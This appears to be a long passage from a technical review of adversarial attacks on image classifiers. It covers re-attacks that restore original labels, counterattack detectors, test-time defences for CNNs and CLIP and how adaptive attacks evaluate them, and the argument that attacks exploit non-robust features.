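| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 100% | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 0.208 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 91.9% | 1.184 | 0.0084 | 0.324 |
| ImageNet | BIM | 99.9% | 0.235 | 0.0010 | 0.619 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 100% | 0.145 | 0.0005 | 0.446 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 99.2% | 0.154 | 0.0080 | 0.476 |
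| ImageNet | JSMA | 99.8% | 1.243 | 0.0014 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet | LocalSearch | 98.9% | 6.369 | 0.0026 | 0.001 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 100% | 23.074 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

Every rate is above 90%, and this is also true with FGSM or DeepFool as the re-attack. Re-attacks also reversed at least 97.9% of adversarial recordings for each of five attacks on a network that recognises ten spoken commands.

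The re-attacks are extremely short compared with the original attacks. BIM moved CIFAR-10 images by 0.270 on average, and the BIM re-attack moved them by 0.0008, about 340 times less. Re-attacks on DeepFool examples from MNIST are an exception, at about a tenth the length of the original attack, and Morimoto and colleagues don't explain why.

The lengths of FGSM re-attacks may greatly overstate the distance to the boundary. On ImageNet they are all between 0.0193 and 0.0237, whatever the original attack. Shifting each of an image's 150,528 values by 0.00005 gives a length of 0.0194, and the shortest FGSM re-attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also match a shift of 0.00005 per value, so 0.00005 is probably the smallest step the software tried. BIM re-attacks on the same ImageNet examples were shorter, averaging between 0.0001 and 0.0084.

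The cosines show that a re-attack rarely retraces the original perturbation. For BIM against BIM on CIFAR-10, the cosine of 0.83 means the re-attack was about 34 degrees off the exact reverse direction. For FGSM against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the cosine was 0.448. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, so roughly 72% of the values moved back and 28% moved further from the original. In a linear two-class classifier, all of them would have moved back. The closest match was DeepFool against Carlini–Wagner examples, with a cosine of 0.978 on CIFAR-10, perhaps because both methods look for the shortest L2 route across a boundary.

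HopSkipJump on ImageNet is the most extreme case. Its cosine of about 0.005 is hardly larger than expected for two random directions in a space with this many dimensions, yet the re-attacks reversed at least 99.7% of the examples. The perturbations were also very long, at 23.074, possibly because HopSkipJump sometimes fails to find a good adversarial example on ImageNet.

Morimoto and colleagues suggest that a perpendicular step can still work if the wrong region bulges into the correct one. But the way HopSkipJump searches may be enough to explain why such a step works. An untargeted HopSkipJump attack stops just outside the region of the original label, so the re-attack only has to cross the nearest boundary to return to the original class, even when the original image is far away in another direction.

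### Targeted attacks

Reversal was less reliable when Morimoto and colleagues used targeted attacks. They aimed at the classes the classifier had ranked second to fifth on the clean image, then re-attacked as before. The table compares the second-ranked and fifth-ranked targets, with FGSM as the re-attack.

| Attack | MNIST, 2nd | MNIST, 5th | CIFAR-10, 2nd | CIFAR-10, 5th | ImageNet, 2nd | ImageNet, 5th |
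|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.0% | 17.2% | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.2% | 87.1% | 99.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.3% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 98.8% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 85.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.4% | 92.8% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

The decline for BIM and Carlini–Wagner fits the idea that third classes get in the way of reversal. These attacks look for small perturbations, so their examples should lie close to the edge of the target's region whatever the target's original rank. Overshoot is therefore unlikely to explain the decline. Morimoto and colleagues illustrate the failures with two-dimensional maps of the classifier's feature space. The re-attack moves one adversarial image into a class that lies between the wrong class and the original. Another image is close to its original class,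 but the re-attack sends it in a different direction. Such maps distort distances, so they are better as illustrations than as measurements.

Targeted FGSM fails much more abruptly. On CIFAR-10, its reversal rate drops from 95.7% for the second-ranked target to 27.0% for the third, and the average perturbation grows from 1.064 to 6.075. FGSM moves in a straight line from the original image and can't turn towards the target, so it may have to travel a long way and pass through several other classes before it reaches the right one. For the fifth-ranked target the reversal rate is 12.2%, hardly better than a random guess among the nine other classes.

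### Why the two studies disagree about BIM

Worzyk and Kramer reversed hardly any BIM examples on CIFAR-10, while Morimoto and colleagues reversed all 1,000 of theirs. The two studies seem to have used the same settings. Both used their software's defaults, and both libraries' defaults for BIM are a size limit of 0.3, a step of 0.05 and ten steps.

The two libraries use these numbers differently. CleverHans takes all ten steps, even if the label changes after the first. An older copy of its code, from around the time of the 2018 experiments, has the same defaults and also runs every step. Morimoto and colleagues used Foolbox, a library built around finding the smallest perturbation that succeeds (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017, *Foolbox*). According to *Gradient-based attacks*, a page of Foolbox's documentation, 0.3 and 0.05 are only starting values for BIM. Foolbox then runs a binary search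 over both numbers to find a smaller perturbation that still works, and each run stops as soon as the label changes. Morimoto and colleagues don't give their Foolbox version, but an earlier release has the same defaults.

The perturbation lengths confirm that Foolbox made this adjustment. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a single step that changes every value by 0.05 has an L2 length of 2.77. This is ten times the average length of a whole BIM attack in Morimoto and colleagues' experiment, and more than 3,000 times the length of their BIM re-attack. In CleverHans, a BIM perturbation can reach a length of 16.6, about 60 times the average attack in their experiment.

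Overshoot therefore looks like the main reason for the disagreement, and the rest of Worzyk and Kramer's data supports this. They modified FGSM to find the smallest step that worked. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises its perturbation, and its default confidence margin in CleverHans is zero. Both attacks should have stopped near the boundary, and nearly all of the examples they produced on MNIST were reversible.

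Overshoot may have left the BIM examples too deep in the wrong region for the re-attack to get them out, or it may have pushed the original class out of second place, so that they ended up in a third class. Worzyk and Kramer's results favour competition from third classes, at least on CIFAR-10. There, FGSM re-attacks on BIM examples were shorter on average than FGSM attacks on clean images, so the examples that left the wrong class didn't have to move unusually far. Yet hardly any returned to their original class. The reversal rate was 0.26%, far below the 11% that random guessing would give, so the images must have gone systematically to other classes or kept the same label. Worzyk and Kramer counted the re-attacks that changed the label but don't report the number, so it's hard to tell which happened.

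The studies also used different networks, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Researchers could settle the question by running BIM on one network, stopping some attacks when the label changes, letting the others take all ten steps, and re-attacking both sets in the same way.

### How the test can mislead

A high reversal rate may only show that the attack stopped at the boundary. Most of the examples Morimoto and colleagues tested were so close to it that the size of the re-attack hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, they limited the FGSM re-attack to changing each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. It still reversed at least 98.1% of the examples from every attack except LocalSearch, where it reversed 76.2%.

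Some of these examples might stop fooling the classifier once they are saved as image files. The average BIM perturbation on ImageNet, 0.235, comes to about 0.0006 per value when spread evenly over the image, or less than a sixth of a brightness level. Rounding to 8 bits would probably remove most of it. An experimenter who wants to test realistic adversarial images should therefore round them to 8 bits and check that they still fool the classifier before re-attacking. It also makes sense to report reversal rates at several amounts of overshoot, for example by varying the confidence margin κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

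Worzyk and Kramer didn't compare their re-attacks with random steps, but Morimoto and colleagues ran something close to this control. They took a defence for text classifiers that replaces words with synonyms and adapted it to images by adding random noise. The adapted defence made 25 noisy copies of each adversarial image and took a majority vote of their labels.

On CIFAR-10, noise of length 0.001 restored the original label for 13.9% of BIM examples. Gradient re-attacks of about the same length restored it for all of them, so the direction of the step matters at that scale. But noise of length 1.0 restored 79.7%, and on ImageNet it restored 98.8%, almost as many as the re-attack. If a long reverse step restores the original label, the gradient may have contributed little.

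These results differ from what a flat boundary would produce. Right next to a flat boundary, about half of all random directions lead back across it, so the vote should restore the correct label about half the time. HopSkipJump examples behaved roughly like this at the smallest noise level, where the vote restored between 52.5% and 63.3% of them. Rates above 90% mean that most directions lead back, and Morimoto and colleagues infer that the wrong region bulges into the correct one at these points. This agrees with the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured near perturbed images. However, a vote among 25 noisy copies can succeed far more often than a single copy, because the vote will usually be right even if only 60% of the copies have the right label.

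Adversarial examples made with LocalSearch give the clearest evidence that the gradient helps. Noise restored at most 17.0% of them on CIFAR-10 and 42.1% on ImageNet, while FGSM re-attacks restored 91.1% and 98.1%.

The meaning of a reversal rate depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a wrong label can only change to the right one, so the reversal rate just measures how often the label changes. With ten classes, a random choice among the other nine is right 11.1% of the time, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is right 0.1% of the time. The 12.2% for targeted FGSM on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to chance, while the 15.6% on ImageNet is about 150 times chance.

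A tougher baseline would skip the re-attack and return the class that the classifier ranks second on the adversarial image. Neither study reports how often this guess is right, so it isn't clear how much the re-attack adds.

### Clean images and detection

Because a re-attack causes clean images to be misclassified, a defence based on reversal must first detect the adversarial ones. The re-attack can also help with this. Worzyk and Kramer found that it usually had to move adversarial images less than clean ones to change their labels, and they proposed using a threshold on this distance to identify adversarial images. BIM examples were again the hardest to separate from clean images, as one would expect if they had overshot the boundary.

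In *Attack as Defense* (2021), Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured the difference with CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest perturbation needed to change an image's label. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average score of 0.385, compared with 0.033 for BIM examples and 0.0005 for Carlini–Wagner examples. FGSM examples scored 0.274, much closer to the clean images. Computing an untargeted score took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, far too slow for practical use. Their detector instead attacks each incoming image with an iterative method, counts the steps until the label changes, and flags the image as adversarial if the count is unusually low.

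In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), Rottmann, Maag and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this should work for the Carlini–Wagner attack. They prove that a successful attack converges to a point on the class boundary if it runs for long enough. If it stops within a small distance r of that point, then under some further assumptions about the network and the step size, a second Carlini–Wagner attack stays within 3r of the point until it changes the label. The second perturbation is therefore at most 4r long, and it shrinks towards zero as the first attack gets closer to its limit. Clean images need not be near a boundary. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their detector reached an AUROC of up to 99.73%, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 99.73% of the time. They note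 that such detectors work less well against attacks that don't minimise their perturbations.

Morimoto and colleagues combined Zhao and colleagues' detector with their own re-attack. On ImageNet, with BIM for both detection and reversal, the combination gave the right label for 98.2% of adversarial images, averaged over four attacks. But accuracy on clean images was only 87.6%, because the detector wrongly flagged the other 12.4% and the re-attack then changed their labels. If 100 out of 10,000 images were adversarial, the system would correct the labels of about 98 but mislabel more than 1,200 clean images. A detector that flags fewer images reduces this damage but misses more attacks. On CIFAR-10, one version left 96.4% of clean images alone but caught only 77.5% of adversarial ones.

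This experiment gives another hint about overshoot. With the BIM detector on CIFAR-10, the system flagged 81.2% of FGSM examples and gave the right label for 63.2%, so the FGSM re-attack succeeded on about 78% of the examples that reached it, compared with 99.2% in the main experiment. The two experiments used different classifiers, and Morimoto and colleagues took this set-up from Zhao and colleagues, whose FGSM examples were nearly as robust as clean images. If the new FGSM examples were similar, many of them would have been well past the boundary.

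An attacker who knows about the defence could deliberately overshoot. This would make the adversarial image harder to detect by how easily it can be re-attacked, and probably harder to reverse, though it usually requires a larger and more visible perturbation. To counter such attacks, Zhao and colleagues added adversarial training and a second detector for large distortions. They report that the success rate of their adaptive attacks then fell from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10. That result is for the combined defence, so it doesn't show how well the re-attack test would work alone.

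## Other ways to restore the class, and what each one needs to know

Researchers have also restored labels with information that a re-attack doesn't use, including the true label, the regular structure of natural images, and records of how earlier attacks swapped classes. The closer this information is to the true label, the less we can learn about the attack from a restored label.

### Steps that use the true label

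Steps towards the true label can correct a classifier's mistakes on clean, unattacked images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, took 100 small steps from each image, always against the sign of the loss gradient. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The steps raised VGG16's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.59% to 100%.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, studied the same operation as a security risk. They call a misclassified image that has been perturbed into its correct class a "hypocritical example", and they worry that someone could perturb a test set this way to make a faulty model pass inspection. They therefore tested deliberately bad networks as well as good ones, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table combines some of their results with those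 of Kim and colleagues and with an earlier experiment in *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples*.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.15% | 100% | Kim and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 100% | Tao and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 84.08% | 96.92% | Tao and colleagues |
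| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | CIFAR-100 | 59.19% | 84.87% | Tao and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Tiny-ImageNet | 47.23% | 71.95% | Tao and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, trained on random labels | CIFAR-10 | 9.8% | 100% | Tao and colleagues |
| Multilayer perceptron, untrained | CIFAR-10 | 8.56% | 99.56% | Tao and colleagues |
| VGG-16, untrained | CIFAR-10 | 9.76% | 57.25% | Tao and colleagues |
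| LeNet, untrained | MNIST | 10.57% | 87.27% | *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples* |
| LeNet, untrained | CIFAR-10 | 10.31% | 53.38% | *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples* |

The untrained networks, and the one trained on random labels, had learned nothing that would help them recognise a cat or a truck. Before the steps, they did about as well as guessing. The steps still produced the correct label, often for nearly every image, because each gradient was aimed at that label. So restoring the class this way doesn't require the network to have learned any feature of it, subtle or prominent.

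Adversarially trained networks are more interesting because the steps sometimes fail on them. Assuming that images already classified correctly stayed correct, the steps fixed about 81% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 63% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. When Tao and colleagues tried to push the same misclassified images into other wrong classes, they succeeded much less often than with the true class, especially on the two datasets with more classes. The gap suggests that the images still contained some evidence for their true class that the network could use. This comparison is much better evidence about features than the success rate alone.

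Changes that restore the correct label can also make an image less natural. Kim and colleagues estimated that larger steps moved the altered images further from the set of natural images. They also tried effectively removing the size limit and letting each step change a pixel value by 0.1. The resulting pictures were unrecognisable to people, but ResNet-50 labelled 87.62% of them correctly, a higher share than for the originals.

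It is harder to find one perturbation that helps many images than one that harms many. A shared attack only has to push each image out of its own class, in any direction, whereas a shared aid has to leave every image in its own class. Kim and colleagues had some success, but only after retraining the network on images with noise added in directions in which natural images hardly vary. *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples* claims that attacks and reverse attacks are essentially symmetric. That may hold for small steps from one image, but not when one perturbation has to work for many images.

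Using a separate perturbation for each class avoids much of this problem. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) compute these perturbations during training, when the labels are available. They train the network to bring its prediction for an attacked image closer to its prediction for an "inverse adversarial example", a copy of the image moved further into its correct class. Some other adversarial training methods use the prediction for the clean image as the target, which is unhelpful if that prediction is wrong. Dong and colleagues report better robustness and better accuracy on clean images, and the trained network needs no label or extra step when it is used.

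Salman and colleagues also use one pattern per class, as a patch or a surface texture. Their method requires knowing the label, which isn't a problem for someone designing an object such as a drone's landing pad. The researchers placed patches at random positions on ImageNet photographs, and patches covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by 26.3%. When they then corrupted the patched images in 15 different ways, accuracy was on average 31.7 percentage points higher than without the patch. But a patch made for tigers is close to a machine-readable "tiger" label. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, someone who controlled every pixel could simply write the label into the image.

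Another method needs labels only during training. *Brain-inspired reverse adversarial examples* trains a small "calibrater" network on labelled images that have been rotated and recoloured. The calibrater multiplies each new image by a correction before it reaches the main classifier. On strongly altered CIFAR-10 images, this raised ResNet18's accuracy from 48.35% to 66.46%. A calibrater trained for a different network, MobileNet, raised ResNet18's accuracy to 64.13%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on ResNet18's particular weights. The calibrater had probably learned to undo some of the rotation and recolouring.

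### The structure of natural images

Mao and colleagues look for a signal that needs no label even in training. Their method relies on a contrastive loss, which measures whether a network gives similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to copies of different images. The copies are random crops with random changes of colour. If z_i is the feature vector of copy i, the loss is

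$$L_s = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\, s_{ij}\,\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/T)} \right]$$

where s_ij is 1 if copies i and j both come from the image being tested and 0 otherwise, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. A small two-layer network, trained on clean images, computes z from the classifier's own late features.

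Attacks on the classifier also raise this loss, although they aren't designed to. The defence adds a little noise to the incoming image, then takes 40 gradient steps to lower the loss. The change can be up to twice the attack's size limit. The classifier then labels the result. Every image gets the same treatment, so the defence doesn't need a detector.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on networks that already had adversarial training. For one CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and from 60.90% to 63.83% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also compared the late features of clean, attacked and repaired images where the repair had restored the original class. On average, the repaired features were only about 10% closer to the clean ones than the attacked features had been. The repair restored the class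 without removing most of the displacement, much as a re-attack can restore a class without reversing the original perturbation.

They argued that the defence would also work against attackers who knew about it. Such an attacker would try to make the classification loss high and the contrastive loss low, by maximising

$$L_c(x', y) - \lambda L_s(x')$$

where L_c is the classification loss and λ sets how much effort goes into evading the defence. Raising λ did reduce the benefit of the defence, but it also made the attack on the classifier weaker. Mao and colleagues concluded that the attacker's best choice was λ = 0, which means ignoring the defence.

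An independent test contradicted that conclusion. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences, including this one, that do extra optimisation on each input. They attacked the classifier and the repair procedure together, computing gradients with a simple approximation of the repair and averaging over the repair's random choices. Accuracy fell to 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the same network without the defence. The defence also made classification 407 times slower.

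Croce and colleagues say that the defence weakens the network. A drop of one percentage point is weak evidence for that, particularly as they processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have made the defence less effective. But when they repeated the original paper's attacks with the smaller batches, they got almost the same results as the paper, so the batch size is unlikely to explain why the gain disappeared.

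Croce and colleagues also found a flaw in the AutoAttack figure. By default, AutoAttack returns the original photograph if it can't find an adversarial example or if the network already mislabels the image. The attack failed on about 60% of images, so most of the supposedly attacked images that reached the defence were clean. Substituting clean images hides cases in which an attack fell just short of the boundary and the repair step then pushed the image over it. When the researchers kept the failed attempts and used a stronger attack, still aimed only at the classifier, the defence reached 63.9%.

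This last figure is the most useful for judging reversal, because the attacker did not try to evade the repair. The network was getting 40.6% of the images wrong, and the defence raised its accuracy by 4.5 points, a net gain equal to about one error in nine. Some of those errors had nothing to do with the attack, but the gain is still far below the reversal rates of over 90% for re-attacks on ordinary networks, where many of the adversarial examples were almost on the boundary. Restoring natural structure seems to help with some attacks on robust networks, but it falls well short of reversing most of them.

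Two other defences in the study are closely related to the re-attack. Hedge Defense raises the loss summed over all the classes, on the theory that a wrong prediction is easier to change than a correct one. Its reported accuracy was 65.70%, but Croce and colleagues measured 61.0%, below the 63.0% of the undefended network. Anti-adversary does the opposite of a re-attack and makes the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical accidents, this can't change the label. Its reported accuracy of 79.2% came from making gradients and confidence scores less useful to the attacker. An attack that used only the predicted labels reduced it to 66.6%, the same as the undefended network.

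### Counterattacks for CLIP

Since 2025, new test-time defences have focused on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns both images and captions, such as "a photo of a panda", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It then picks the class whose caption has the embedding most similar to the image's. Because CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on, retraining it to resist attacks on one dataset risks damaging its performance on others, so defences that leave its weights unchanged are more attractive.

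Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed the first of these counterattacks. If f is the image encoder and x′ the incoming image, the method looks for

$$\delta_c = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \lVert f(x' + \delta) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

The method moves the embedding as far as it can from where it started. It uses no label, not even the one CLIP currently predicts. At the starting point the distance is zero and there is no useful direction to follow, so the search begins from random noise and takes two gradient steps.

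To avoid damaging clean images, the method first measures how much the noise n moves the embedding:

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x' + n) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert f(x') \rVert}$$

Xing and colleagues found that small amounts of noise moved the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, but stronger noise moved them disproportionately more. They call this "false stability". If τ is below 0.2, the method treats the image as possibly attacked and runs the counterattack. Otherwise it returns the image with only the noise added.

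Worzyk and Kramer, like Zhao and colleagues, used the opposite signal for detection, flagging images whose labels were unusually easy to change. Overshoot plausibly explains the difference. Xing and colleagues made their adversarial images with PGD, and a little noise shouldn't easily change the label of an image that PGD has pushed deep into the wrong region. A detector tuned to images near the boundary could miss these examples, and a detector that looks for unusually stable labels could miss images from an attack that stops early.

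The counterattack only moves the image away from its current embedding, not specifically towards the correct class, so the image could end up in a third class, as it can after a re-attack. Xing and colleagues nevertheless report consistent gains on 16 datasets over versions of Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary adapted for CLIP, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. This suggests that the correct class often still ranks high after the original attack, though an attack that pushed it further down the ranking might change that.

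Later work has concentrated on how far and in which direction to push. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) explores orthogonal directions, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide an adaptive counterattack. According to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), existing defences of this kind get much worse as attacks become stronger, because their correction strength suits only a narrow range of attack sizes. Its method compares how far weak and strong noise move the embedding, and uses the relative increase to set the correction strength for each image. This addresses overshoot without requiring the size of the attack, and the paper reports substantial gains on 12 datasets as well as on ImageNet and its variants.

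It is less clear how these methods would do against an attacker who plans for them. *Diversifying Counterattacks* says that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them. *ATAC* (2025), which bases its correction on augmented copies of the image, claims "nontrivial robustness even against adaptive attacks". Each paper proposes its own defence, so these assessments are less independent than the tests by Croce and colleagues. Given the results of those tests, it makes sense to treat the newer gains as provisional.

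### A record of past attacks

To guess the original class from the wrong label, Li and colleagues use a record of what the same attack did to other images. Suppose the record contains n_j images that ended up with wrong label j, and there are D classes. The estimated probability that a new image with label j came from class k is

$$p_j^k = \frac{\frac{1}{D} + \sum_x p(y_k \mid x)}{1 + n_j}$$

where the sum runs over those n_j images and p(y_k | x) is the probability that the classifier gave class k before the attack. With no relevant images in the record, every class gets the same probability.

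They built the record from half of their 36,500 scene photographs, which cover 365 classes, and tested it on the other half. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Its last column instead shows how often the true class was among the classifier's own top five labels for the attacked image.

| Attack | Original class is the first guess | Original class is in the first five guesses | True class is in the classifier's top five |
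|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.68% | 44.48% | 82.59% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.30% | 37.70% | 64.06% |
| FGSM, least likely class as target | 6.04% | 18.22% | 0.70% |
| FGSM, random class as target | 0.31% | 1.37% | 9.30% |

A random guess among the 364 other classes would be right 0.27% of the time, and five guesses would include the right class 1.37% of the time. The record is therefore useless when the attacker picks targets at random, but it helps when the attacker always picks the least likely class, because that choice depends on what was in the picture. A kitchen and a beach, for example, tend to have different least likely classes. The method exploits regularities in how the attack picks its new label, and it can work without any information about how the perturbation changed the pixels.

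The re-attack studies don't compare their results with reading the answer from the classifier's own ranking, and the last column gives some idea of how well that would work. DeepFool is a poor test because the true label was still in first place for 42.54% of its images, compared with only 16.72% under untargeted FGSM. When FGSM made the top label wrong, the true class was among the next four about 57% of the time. After an untargeted attack, the logits may therefore already contain much of the information a re-attack needs. After an attack aimed at the least likely class, the true class was almost never ranked that high, which fits the earlier argument that targeted attacks push it down among the other classes.

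More confident attacks were also harder to undo. Li and colleagues required untargeted FGSM attacks on AlexNet to reach a minimum probability for the wrong class. The first guess was right 15.80% of the time with no minimum, 10.34% with a minimum of 0.6, and 8.29% with a minimum of 0.9. They suspect that the attack often couldn't reach such high confidence in the usual neighbouring class and went to a less predictable one instead.

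### Saliency masks and what deep layers keep

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, restored labels with a saliency mask, which marks the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. They used optimisation to find a small region whose removal, for example by blurring, sharply lowers the score of the predicted class. In an adversarial image, this removes the evidence for the wrong label. The procedure needs access to the classifier and its current prediction, but not the true label. Applying the masks to adversarial images restored the label predicted for the clean image in 40.64% of 5,000 cases.

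In those cases, enough evidence for the original class must have remained in the rest of the image. It's harder to say what the mask removed. Blurring weakens fine-grained perturbations wherever they are, so some labels might also have returned if a random region of the same size had been blurred instead. Testing this would show how much the mask's location mattered.

Feature inversion reconstructs an image that would produce the activations at a given layer of the network. *Feature Disruptive Attack* (2019) applied it to ordinary attacks, which target the classifier's final output, and found that deep layers still carried much of the clean image after the label had changed. If the information about the original object is still there, a reversal doesn't have to recreate it and may only need to change how the last layers weigh it. The paper's own attack instead disrupts the features at every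 layer.

The result doesn't hold equally for every network. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the logits. For a non-robust model, an attack did change the reconstructions. That might mean the attack had altered much of the image information in the logits, or that the generator had never learned to interpret such unusual logits. More generally, reconstructions are limited as evidence because they show what a generator can recover from the activations, which may not be what the classifier relies on.

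## The case that attacks work through subtle features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers are easy to attack because they are good at finding patterns that predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use any such pattern, whether or not a person would notice it. Some of these patterns are subtle features, which make the network more accurate on ordinary photographs but also leave it open to attack.

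### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions assume two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry an image looks, or respond to a pattern that nobody could name. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

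It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. The average in the second formula is then negative, so an attack can not only weaken the feature but make it point towards the wrong class.

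For example, suppose an image consists of two independent measurements. The first, which is prominent, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second is faint, averaging +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. After rescaling, the prominent measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the faint one 0.89, so the faint one predicts the class better. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of the prominent one falls to 0.57 and that of the faint one to −0.89.

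If the variation within each class is Gaussian, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance. Here the prominent measurement has a weight of 1 and the faint one has a weight of 40, so an average member of the positive class, with measurements of 1 and 0.1, scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 0.2 reduces the score to 0.8 − 4 = −3.2 and changes the label, even though the prominent measurement still clearly favours the original class. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this model and show that adversarial training makes the classifier treat every measurement as noisier than it is, which reduces its reliance on the faint ones.

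### Training on relabelled images

To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Perturb the image towards t with 100 steps of PGD, keeping the total change within an L2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, this is about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 per value.
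4. Label the perturbed image t. A person still sees the original object, so the label looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

They chose the target class t in two ways. In random relabelling, each image gets a random target. In fixed relabelling, the target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog is labelled "frog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine categories such as dog, bird and insect.

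| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in its nine categories. If the test set has equally many images of each original class, always answering "dog" would score 58%, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

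Fixed relabelling gives lower accuracy but is the more demanding test. In the training data, pictures that look like cats are labelled "deer", and those labelled "cat" are pictures of birds, perturbed so that the first network classified them as cats. When the new network is given an ordinary photograph of a cat, the visible features point to "deer". It can label the photograph "cat" only if real cats contain the patterns the attack added to the birds. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label suggested by the visible features 16.2% of the time.

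Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment but attacked an adversarially trained network in step 3. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's predictions, so they should contain much less information about the target class.

| Network attacked | Random relabelling, correct label | Fixed relabelling, correct label | Fixed relabelling, label suggested by visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
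| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With fixed relabelling, the new network now learned mostly from what the pictures visibly showed. With random relabelling, it still reached 25.2%, well above chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) discuss the likely reason in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to published comments on the original paper. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature uncorrelated with the label, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, creating a weak correlation that a network can learn from. Under fixed relabelling, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so a network that learns from this feature will tend to mistake cats for dogs. Some of the 63.3% accuracy under random relabelling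 may therefore come from robust features, but this is much less likely for the 43.7% under fixed relabelling.

Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the new network may just be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the images can't just be encoding the first network's weights. They accept that the new network copies the first one's features, but argue that this would help on real photographs only if those features were useful there. The features may not all be subtle, however. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* found recognisable traits of the target class in some targeted perturbations.

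The account also explains why an adversarial image made to fool one network often fools others too, which is called transfer. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar subtle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-relabelling images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

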